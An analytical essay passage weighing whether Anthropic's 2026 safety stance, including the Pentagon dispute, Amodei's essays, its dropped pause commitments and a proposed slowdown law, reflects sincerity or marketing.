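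Anthropic gave up a valuable customer over a principle. It sought assurances from the US government that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute brought Anthropic publicity, some of it flattering, but a company interested only in sales would probably have kept the Pentagon as a customer.

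### Anthropic's conduct in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* was longer than the essay on benefits, at about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026). In it, Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether humanity had the maturity to use it. He evidently wanted attention for the essay, since he shared it with reporters before publication, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In 2024 he had written that he and Anthropic would probably go on talking mostly about risks. The new essay was consistent with that, which makes it less likely that *Machines of Loving Grace* marked a switch from warnings to promises to please investors, but it gave people who already thought the warnings were advertising no reason to change their minds.

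The commenter 2001zhaozhao was struck by how many opinions Amodei shared with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Reducesuffering replied that both drew on an online community that had worried about AI for 20 years. If so, Anthropic did not invent these fears to sell Claude, since they are older than the company and people with nothing to sell hold them too. But the agreement between Amodei and AI 2027 is then not independent confirmation of the fears.

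In the January essay, Amodei asked for limited rules, and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, came away thinking slightly better of Anthropic, but accused Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism" for placing himself between two extremes and treating people who warn more plainly as unreasonable. His complaint that Amodei plays down the danger conflicts with the view that Anthropic exaggerates it to advertise itself.

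In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause under certain conditions even if competitors carried on. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

This event supports the cynical reading more than any other that year. A promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as the race intensified. Hacker News users had debated the underlying issue in June. Mitthrowaway2 also considered AI a threat to society, and claimed to act on that belief by not building and selling world-leading models. TobyTheCamel answered that if Anthropic stopped, one of many other companies would build them instead. That could be true, and a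 sincere person could drop a promise to pause because of it, but every other company in the race can make the same argument.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed legislation for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading AI companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

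Whether that charge is fair depends on who would pay. Risk assessments and outside tests burden small companies more than large ones, although another Hacker News user had pointed out in June that an audit costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the September call, so it is hard to see the plan as an attack on Anthropic's main rivals, though they might all still gain from keeping newcomers out.

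The waiting period fits the charge least well, because it would hurt the leaders most, including Anthropic, and give everyone behind them two or three months to catch up. It is also consistent with the February decision if Amodei is willing to slow down only when his competitors must too. He could show he means it by having Anthropic observe the waiting period before any law requires it.
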